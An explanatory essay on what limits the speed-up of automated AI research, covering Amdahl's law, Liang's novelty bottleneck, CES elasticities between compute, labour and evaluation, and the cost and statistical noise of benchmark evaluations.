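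The comparison with other sciences is weak evidence, because no science has increased its research effort a thousandfold in a few years, and a slow expansion leaves time to find new methods. The point about the length of experiments is stronger, because the 8 days in the example are partly a choice. Forethought lists smaller experiments and early stopping among the ways to get more from a fixed amount of compute, and both also save time. A team that trained smaller models and got results in 2 days instead of 8 could do about 180 runs in a row each year instead of about 45, if the other steps took no time.

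Stopping early can save evaluation time as well. Suppose an automatic rule ends three quarters of the runs after 2 days, and the team evaluates only the rest. An idea whose run is stopped then takes 6 days, including coding, and the others still take 20. The average drops to 9.5 days, which is 2.1 times faster without more processors. This assumes the rule rarely stops a run that would have turned out well. Davidson's optimism about such methods comes from conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning, not from measurements of the time saved.

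According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current tests of AI research agents leave out obstacles, including the long time needed to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. A result from a small model after two days is useful only if it predicts what happens in a large one.

The longest step is usually training the main model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts such runs at three months or more. If a company took a year to produce each new model, including three months for the final run, making everything else ten times faster would cut the year to 3.9 months, a speed-up of 3.1 times. Even if everything else took no time at all, the speed-up would be 4 times.

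Companies could avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same capability with less training. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention both but say it is unclear how far either approach can go. They also say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes of this kind hold back AI progress.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total compute as a present-day laboratory but fewer researchers and much less time. They think readers who expect this company to make far less progress than the present-day laboratory should also expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make far more.

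Amdahl's law shows why the second conclusion doesn't follow automatically. In the 20-day cycle, people spend 12 days on coding, evaluating and deciding. If they worked ten times more slowly, a cycle would take 128 days and research would be 6.4 times slower. If they worked ten times faster while the runs still took 8 days, a cycle would take 9.2 days and research would be only 2.17 times faster. The thought experiment supports a large acceleration only if faster researchers can also shorten the experiments, which Davidson expects them to do.

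### Liang's novelty bottleneck

So far the steps that do not get faster have had fixed lengths. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks how much human effort a task needs when AI agents do most of the work, and whether that effort grows with the size of the task. The model treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A share *ν* of them is novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort, *H*, has four parts:

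- **Specification:** people have to explain the novel decisions, which takes effort *νE*.
- **Verification:** they have to inspect at least some fraction of the output, which takes *c*ᵥ*E*.
- **Correction:** small errors accumulate and pull the work off course, so people have to step in at regular intervals. This takes *c*꜀*E*.
- **Decomposition:** they have to divide the task into pieces that an agent can handle, which takes *c*ₔ*E*.

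Adding these gives:

*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*ₔ) × *E*

Doubling the size of a task therefore doubles the human effort. Better agents reduce the four numbers in brackets, but human effort stays proportional to *E* unless all four are zero. Liang compares *ν* to the serial share in Amdahl's law.

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions with four kinds of agent and task, and estimated the exponent *α* in the relation *H* ∼ *E*^*α*. An exponent of 1 means effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. The four estimates were between 0.999 and 1.004.

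These exponents are not evidence about real work, because in the simulation every decision has the same chance of being novel and the same average cost, so total effort has to be proportional to the number of decisions. Liang says that the linear growth is an assumption and that the simulations don't prove the model. The field studies the paper cites mostly compare productivity with and without AI tools, or agents' success on easier and harder tasks. They don't measure how human effort changes as the same kind of task gets larger.

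In the simulation, agents that made fewer mistakes and caught most of them themselves needed less correction but just as much specification. With 30% of decisions novel, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision. Calculated from the paper's settings, this consisted of 0.49 units of correction, 0.30 of specification and 0.05 of verification. The improved agent needed only 0.36 units, of which 0.30 was still specification. The same people could therefore handle 2.3 times as many decisions. Further improvements of this kind could raise this to at most 2.8 times, unless the agents also became better at predicting what people want.

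The result depends on five assumptions, and Liang discusses what happens when each one fails.

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One general instruction can settle many smaller decisions, so specification takes less effort and may grow slightly more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | Agents get some partly novel decisions right, which reduces effort per decision but leaves growth linear |
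| People must inspect output to verify it | Automatic tests or formal proofs can keep verification effort constant as the task grows |
| People know what they want in advance | In exploratory work they find out as they go, so they have to stay involved; an agent with goals of its own would fall outside the model |
| Agents do not learn during a task | The share of novel decisions can shrink as the work proceeds, so specification effort may grow much more slowly than the task |

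Learning during a task would make the largest difference. If the chance that a decision is novel fell as 1/*t*, where *t* is the decision's position in the task, people would have to specify about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 and about 9 in a task of 5,000, compared with 300 and 1,500 if the share of novel decisions stayed at 30%. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no existing system learned this way.

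Automatic checking removes the verification term but leaves specification, because an agent can't work out the right answer from a test that rejects a wrong one. If people can also state the whole goal at the start, their effort stops growing with the task. Liang's example is the search for good training settings. An agent with a fixed score to improve can try ten settings or ten thousand without further instructions.

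Much of AI research has goals that people can't state so completely. A change might raise the score but make the model more expensive to run or its behaviour harder to predict, and the team may decide how much that matters only when it sees the result. Each such decision adds to the specification. Spreading these decisions over more people shortens the wait, but the people then have to coordinate. In an example with 5,000 decisions, Liang gives each person agents that multiply output by ten and cut the human effort per decision to a tenth. The lower effort cuts the shortest possible completion time from 100 units to 55, and would cut it further if each person didn't also produce more work for the others to integrate. Liang chose the coordination overhead in this example, so the size of the gain is only illustrative.

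## Diminishing returns and how far compute can replace other inputs

In most of the examples so far, neither compute nor evaluation could replace the other. Screening was the exception, because it let spare compute do part of the evaluators' work. To describe how far one input can replace another, economists use a production function, a formula for the output that a firm gets from each combination of inputs.

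### The constant-elasticity formula

Much of the debate about compute in AI research uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With compute *C* and evaluation *E* as the inputs, research output *Y* is:

*Y* = (*a* × *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is the weight of compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If evaluation became 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising firm would use about *σ*% more compute per unit of evaluation. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The formula is undefined at *σ* = 1, but as *σ* approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, *C*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*).

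In the table, both inputs start at 1 with equal weights. Compute then grows while evaluation stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Limit | Gain from another 1% of compute after the tenfold rise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 0.76% |

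The bottleneck in the invented laboratory corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0 between compute and other inputs. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same figures as Amdahl's law for a cycle that spends half its time on computing. Higher elasticities describe laboratories that can rearrange their work more freely.

You can learn little from a small increase in compute about how easily a laboratory can substitute compute for other inputs. From the starting point, an extra 1% of compute raises output by 0.5% whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1 or 2. Output differs noticeably between these cases only after compute has grown a lot.

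The limit also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering evaluation's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the limit from 2 to 5.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, uses the term "weak links" for the case where the elasticity is below one. The scarcest input then sets a ceiling on output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Their users are not 100 million times as productive, partly because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

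In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), machines and people can replace each other completely within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. The baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

Suppose research consisted of ten equally important tasks with that elasticity. If machines raised the output of five tasks tenfold, total output would rise by only 34%. If they did the same for nine tasks, total output would be 2.6 times as high, and a tenfold increase would require all ten. The laboratory could do better by moving people. If machines took over the first five tasks completely and the people who used to do them doubled the output of the other five, total output would be 2.7 times as high.

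Jones and Tonetti base the value of 0.3 on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour. One review argued for an average of 0.3, and more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Because these figures include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

They also look at what firms pay for computers. When an input becomes cheap and plentiful, its share of total income falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. In the example with equal weights and ten times the compute, compute's share would fall from 50% to 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise to 76% at an elasticity of 2. In the American private sector, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously.

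Most of the historical gain from machines came from giving them more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. The exact figure is doubtful because the paper is preliminary and they identified the tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic.

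*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI research. Better technology can produce more AI research work per unit of compute, and it can shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Buying more processors resembles the first kind of improvement because it lets machines do more of the work they can already do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, the second kind matters more in the long run. For a laboratory limited by evaluation, the second kind would mean having machines do some of the evaluation.

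### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The CES function gives research effort at one moment. To get from effort to progress, economists use a model of idea production that Jones developed for whole economies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI. Rearranged slightly, their version is:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *F*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

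*A* is algorithm quality, which here means algorithmic efficiency. *F* is research effort from the CES function, and *θ* is a constant. The other two symbols each stand for a further source of diminishing returns.

The exponent *λ* is below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". At *λ* = 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.5 times faster.

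The exponent *β* is above zero when ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues published the best-known evidence that they do get harder to find in 2020. Chan, Winter and colleagues summarise such findings as showing that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research labour over time to maintain the same rate of progress.

The ratio *λ*/*β* gives the long-run return to research effort. At a ratio of 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate the ratio for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite their central estimates, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 and highly uncertain.

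Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, which gives the lowest of those ratios. A laboratory raises its compute tenfold, once, and its evaluation capacity stays the same. With equal weights, the effect on progress is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of progress just after the increase | Rise in efficiency before the pace is back to its old level |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 times |
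| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 2.4 | 5.8 times |

At an elasticity of one, the extra compute halves the time to the next doubling of efficiency. Each later doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the advantage fades unless the laboratory keeps adding resources.

Keeping up the original pace with compute alone would take much more of it. At an elasticity of one, the laboratory would need about 3.2 times as much compute for every doubling of efficiency. At 0.5, eight times as much compute would sustain the pace through one doubling, but no amount would sustain it through a second. The example leaves out the possibility that better AI does more of the research itself, which self-sustaining acceleration depends on.

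### Reading an elasticity from spending

Few laboratories could measure the elasticity of their output with respect to an input by changing only that input and watching the result. Economists often use the input's share of total cost as an estimate instead. Jones and Tonetti do this for the American economy, assuming perfect competition.

If an extra dollar spent on compute produced more than an extra dollar spent on staff, a firm that chooses its inputs well would move money to compute until the two were equal. Suppose such a laboratory spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on staff. With constant returns to scale, another 1% of both would cost $1 million and raise research effort by 1%. Another 1% of compute alone would cost $0.6 million and, because every extra dollar has the same effect, raise research effort by 0.6%.

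By this rule, 1% more compute would have raised OpenAI's research effort in 2024 by about two thirds of a per cent, since Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute made up 59% to 75% of its research spending. The range reflects different choices about which staff and spending count as research.

The rule fails when firms can't adjust their inputs freely. If the invented laboratory had signed contracts for chips years in advance, it might spend 80% of its budget on processors. That would suggest an elasticity of 0.8, although the true figure is zero as long as evaluation is the bottleneck. In a chip shortage, the laboratory would buy less compute than it wanted at the going price, and compute's cost share would instead understate its importance.

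The same problem affects evaluation. Experienced researchers who judge results may account for a small part of the budget because a laboratory can't find more of them, however useful they would be. Even when an input's share of the cost equals its output elasticity, that share predicts only the effect of small changes. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an input that makes up half of the cost has an output elasticity of 0.5 today, but 0.09 after it grows tenfold while the other inputs stay fixed.

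### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour, using 27 yearly observations of what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on changing prices. Over this period, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportion should hardly respond. In symbols, with *K* for research compute, *H* for headcount, *w* for wages and *r* for the price of compute:

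ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

The slope of this line, 2.58, is the estimate of *σ*. A 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices therefore went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. A value this high would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

Larger models may need larger experiments, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated the elasticity using the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, instead of the amount of compute. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that the company needs labour and large experiments in fixed proportion.

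The same purchases can imply different elasticities of substitution, depending on how the input is defined. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models need 100 times as much compute as before, and a company uses 100 times as much research compute per employee. If the input is compute, its relative price has fallen tenfold and its use per employee has risen a hundredfold, so the elasticity is 2. If the input is a frontier-scale experiment, its relative price has risen tenfold but the company runs the same number per employee, so the elasticity is 0.

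The two results mostly survived changes in the sample and method:

| Version | Compute as the input | Frontier-scale experiments as the input |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results with different compute prices as similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below one rather than above it. At that value compute would be a weak link, though a mild one, and the standard error of 0.10 makes the estimate easily consistent with a true value of one.

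The data on research compute are the weakest part of the paper. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on what counts as training.

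Assuming a constant ratio is especially harmful to the second estimate, because it fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The second estimate also controls for training compute, and because research compute is always exactly a third of that, only headcount is left to explain. The near-zero elasticity therefore reflects how company headcounts moved with wages and compute prices, and those headcounts include people who do no research.

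The first estimate has better data, but controlling for training compute changed the result more than it should have if the amount of compute were the right input. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates.

Both estimates cover compute and labour but don't treat evaluation as a separate input. The salaries of people who judge results count as labour, and the processors that run tests count as compute. Evaluation could therefore be a bottleneck even if the elasticity is high, for example if compute easily replaced programmers but not the people who interpret results. A low elasticity wouldn't show that evaluation is the bottleneck, because the scarce input might be large experiments whose results are easy to score.

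Cunningham and colleagues discuss a longer list of possible bottlenecks: labour, data, and compute for experiments, for running AI models and for training. Evaluation uses several of these at once, so it is hard to isolate in company accounts.

### The dispute over compute and researchers

Most of the argument about these elasticities concerns the opposite case, in which compute is the scarce input. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, a company might have almost unlimited research labour but only a fixed amount of compute. Whether AI software could then keep improving ever faster depends partly on how well labour can replace compute. The CES formula has the same form for both inputs, so the same ceilings apply whichever is scarce.

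Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five researchers in 2024, before AI agents did much of their work. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour, while compute grew at its usual rate. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

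The five researchers' guesses about overall progress ranged from roughly 2 to 20 times the normal pace. One expected ten years of progress in four or five years, and another expected sixty years' worth in three. With equal weights and no duplicated effort, speed-ups of 2 and 20 correspond to elasticities of about 0.5 and 0.93. Allowing for duplication would raise both figures. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and thought the group was most representative of researchers who expected fairly fast progress.

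*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI. Three mentioned compute as a practical obstacle to automation, since AI agents need compute that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. The four who discussed reliability all said that people would have to inspect an unreliable AI system's work, which could cancel out the time saved. Everyone expected automation over the next five years to focus on work such as coding and debugging. They thought forming hypotheses and analysing results would be harder to automate.

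The forecast about coding held up. By September 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. But in some situations these systems could also predict better than human experts which research ideas would work, so the boundary researchers drew in 2024 has started to shift.

Epoch AI argued on economic grounds that compute would hold back automated research, in a passage quoted in Davidson's note for Forethought. If compute and research labour are complements, faster software progress lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it used a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. It thought this was low enough to stop the acceleration before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

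The table shows the maximum speed of software progress, relative to today's, with fixed compute and unlimited labour. Davidson weights compute and labour equally. The last column gives compute a weight of two thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of its share of research spending.

| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, compute weight of two thirds |
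|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

Davidson accepts the logic but doubts that estimates from other industries apply. Such estimates are hard to get right even for manufacturing. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They are also based on the number of workers a firm has, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

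Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods. Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory with too many workers for its machines can't do much about it this year but can redesign production over a decade. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, which would bring the elasticity close to one.

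Davidson also argues that the essential input is experiments, and that better software lets a laboratory run more of them with the same compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't increase their number if the largest models keep using all available compute. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down.

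This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require frontier-scale experiments. It is weaker evidence that having few of them doesn't slow progress, because the number of researchers rose over the same period. Progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

The ceilings also seem too low to Davidson. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much they could improve experiments and algorithms, so he puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. But this argument depends on his judgement about the maximum speed, which is the quantity in dispute. It also assumes equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a *ρ* of −0.2 gives a maximum speed-up of 7.6. He would presumably reject that figure, so his reasoning would require a *ρ* even closer to zero.

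Davidson orders his reasons roughly by increasing importance, and the last is that progress may need only one productive method. If large experiments are too expensive, researchers could rely on small ones, or improve the tools and instructions around an existing model. The least constrained method would then determine the pace of progress.

He still puts the chance at only 10–40% that better AI software will raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by a factor of 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out such an acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has yet established whether they have to.

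Davidson's replies apply only partly when compute is plentiful but evaluation is scarce. A laboratory could still reorganise, for example by favouring research whose results machines can score, and one productive method might still be enough. Experiments that use less compute would help little, because the laboratory already has more results than it can judge. Smarter AI researchers would relieve the shortage only if they took over some of the evaluation or sent the evaluators better candidates.

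### Measuring the elasticity directly

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They would also test whether algorithms from small training runs work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data. Tests at the largest scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations could run them.

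A similar trial could measure how well compute replaces evaluation. A laboratory would give teams different amounts of compute and evaluators' time, then count the improvements that still looked worthwhile after a thorough check. Without that check, teams with little evaluation might appear productive because they accepted more bad changes.

The trial would need large differences in compute. With equal weights, doubling compute alone would raise output 1.33 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2, a gap that ordinary variation between teams could easily hide. With ten times the compute, output would rise 1.8 and 4.3 times. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to change how they work, because a team that receives ten times its usual compute will probably spend the first few weeks running more of the same experiments.

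## Evaluation that more compute can buy

Some evaluation bottlenecks are shortages of compute. If the invented laboratory judged every change with an automatic test, doubling its compute would let it run 200 experiments a week and evaluate 100. Output would rise from 3 improvements a week to 5, the most the laboratory can integrate, so the elasticity of output with respect to compute would be about 0.74 instead of zero.

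This kind of bottleneck shouldn't last long. If a test took as much compute as an experiment, the laboratory could move a quarter of its experiment processors to testing. It would then run and evaluate 75 experiments a week, which would give 4.5 improvements without new hardware. A laboratory that has idle processors and still can't evaluate its results probably lacks something other than compute.

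### What tests cost to run

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article from the EvalEval Coalition, lists what many benchmarks cost to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests AI agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, using 9 models and 9 benchmarks. That is less than $2 per attempt, but costs vary widely. One run through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. Higher spending did not reliably bring better results. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

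Tests that include training are inherently expensive. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, tests model architectures, so researchers have to train models before they can score an architecture. On each of 16 datasets, they train for 12 hours at each of five learning rates (the setting for how strongly a model adjusts at each step). These 80 training runs take 960 hours on an H100 processor and cost about $2,400. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

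Many university groups can't afford these prices, but a leading company can. Running PaperBench on 50 candidates a week would cost about $25 million a year, or half a percent of the estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

Evaluation costs more when developers test a model repeatedly as they build it. Pythia's developers saved 154 intermediate versions of each of its 16 small open models, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz and colleagues, quoted in the Hugging Face article, observed that testing so many versions can cost more than pretraining.

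Newer models also need more compute per test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that newer models gain more than older ones from extra compute during a test, so a fixed compute budget can understate what they can do. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving with far more compute per task than they ever used in training. A laboratory that compares two versions on a small budget might therefore reject the one that would do better on a large one. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) put the cost of thorough evaluation at millions of dollars a year, although the cost of reaching any given score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

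### What smaller tests lose

Researchers can often get similar rankings by running only a fraction of a benchmark. On HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure tests every model roughly, then tests only the top models in detail. tinyBenchmarks replaced 14,000 exam questions with 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%.

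Agent benchmarks can be shrunk much less because each task requires a long attempt whose result varies randomly. The best method in the Hugging Face article cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time. Tasks that every agent solves or fails don't show which agents are better. For tests that include training, the article found no general method that reduces costs.

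Small benchmark subsets work well for ranking models of very different quality. Most decisions in AI research are harder because they compare two models that differ by a single change and may score within a point of each other. An error of 2% is then larger than the effect researchers are looking for. Subsets chosen from earlier results may also give inaccurate scores for a model with strengths that earlier models lacked.

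### How many questions a small gain needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have written. The score is then an estimate, and statistics can tell researchers how many questions they need to detect a given difference between two models. For 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, the formula is:

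*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *δ* is the difference to detect and *V* is the variance of the score difference on a single question. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution.

When a model gets about half of its answers right, each right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.25. If the two models' scores are unrelated, *V* is 0.5. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or about 9,800 independent questions per model. A 1-point difference takes about 39,000, because halving *δ* quadruples *n*. By comparison, HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164 questions.

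Running the same questions again helps only partly. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so Miller separates this variation from the variation between questions:

variance of the average score = (*B* + *R* ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

*B* measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. *R* is the run-to-run variance, and *k* is the number of runs per question. More runs can make *R* ÷ *k* as small as researchers like, but only more distinct questions reduce the error from *B*.

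τ-bench, a customer-service test, shows both kinds of variation. An agent solved 60% of the tasks in a single run but only 25% of them in all eight runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the agent would have solved fewer than 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. Four runs per question halve the variance, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two thirds.

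Researchers can reduce the effect of *B* by giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. Problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. If *c* is the correlation between the two models' chances of success, and *B* and *R* are the same for both, the variance becomes:

*V* = 2*B*(1 − *c*) + 2*R* ÷ *k*

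The table applies this to a 2-point difference, using the values of *B* and *R* from Miller's example.

| Runs per question | Different questions for each model | Same questions, correlation 0.5 | Same questions, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9,800 | 8,200 | 6,700 |
| 4 | 4,900 | 3,300 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 3,700 | 2,000 | 570 |
| Unlimited | 3,300 | 1,600 | 160 |

Pairing and repetition help much more together than separately, especially when the models differ by only one change. At a correlation of 0.95, 16 runs on 570 questions are as informative as one run on 9,800 unrelated questions, and both designs take between 9,000 and 10,000 attempts per model. Compute can therefore replace most question writing, but about 160 questions are still needed no matter how many times each is run.

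In Miller's example, a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730 questions.

### Noise in real evaluations

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured run-to-run noise and question noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models. At ordinary settings, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the question noise that remained after pairing the two models' results by question, so repeated runs were worth the extra compute. On HumanEval, two models scoring near 50% had to differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one run. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

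The gain was larger for two training runs that started from the same model. Wang tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and found that the noise between attempts at the same problem was about six times as large as the remaining question noise. With 36 attempts per problem, the standard error would fall to about a quarter of what it is with one attempt.

Detecting a gain of about 1.5 percentage points with 80% power would take 18,000 attempts per model, for models that score near 50%. At the prices HAL recorded on a 50-problem version of the benchmark, those attempts would cost between $1,400 and $580,000, depending on the agent.

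Miller shows that lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, can turn run-to-run noise into question noise, which extra runs can't remove. The scores look steadier because the model repeats itself more. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at low and high temperatures, but it was mostly question noise at the low temperature and mostly run-to-run noise at the high one.

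Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error of the scores was 1.9 times what it would be if all 2,500 questions were independent, which made the test about as precise as one with 700 independent questions. A laboratory that used AI to write variations on its existing questions might gain similarly little.

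Common practice falls short of these standards. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Wang groups Messing's paper with work on how scores vary with the wording of the prompt and the choice of AI judge. Adding questions wouldn't remove that variation, but repeating the test with other prompts and judges could reduce it, which also mostly takes more compute.

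Precision matters more when a laboratory tests many candidates. Suppose the invented laboratory can test all 100 of its weekly experiments at 95% confidence and 80% power, and each of the 6 useful changes raises the score by 2 points. It will detect 4.8 of them on average. But about 2.5% of the 94 useless changes, or 2.4 a week, will also show a significant gain by chance, so about a third of the changes that pass will be useless.

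A second test of the seven or so winners would remove nearly all the false ones and keep 3.8 of the useful ones, while adding 7% to the number of tests. The second test should use new questions, since a set that happened to favour a candidate the first time would favour it again.

Even when a test is precise enough to show which of two trained models is better, the difference may come from randomness in training. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences were more common than chance would produce if the models were equally good. Researchers may therefore correctly find that a model with a change is better, even though the change didn't cause the improvement. To rule this out, they have to train several models with the change and several without it,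 so evaluating the change takes more training compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some changes are worth more in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with older and newer methods. They compared methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text).

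In one set of experiments they took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. They then trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. For both designs, the loss fell with compute according to a power law:

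loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

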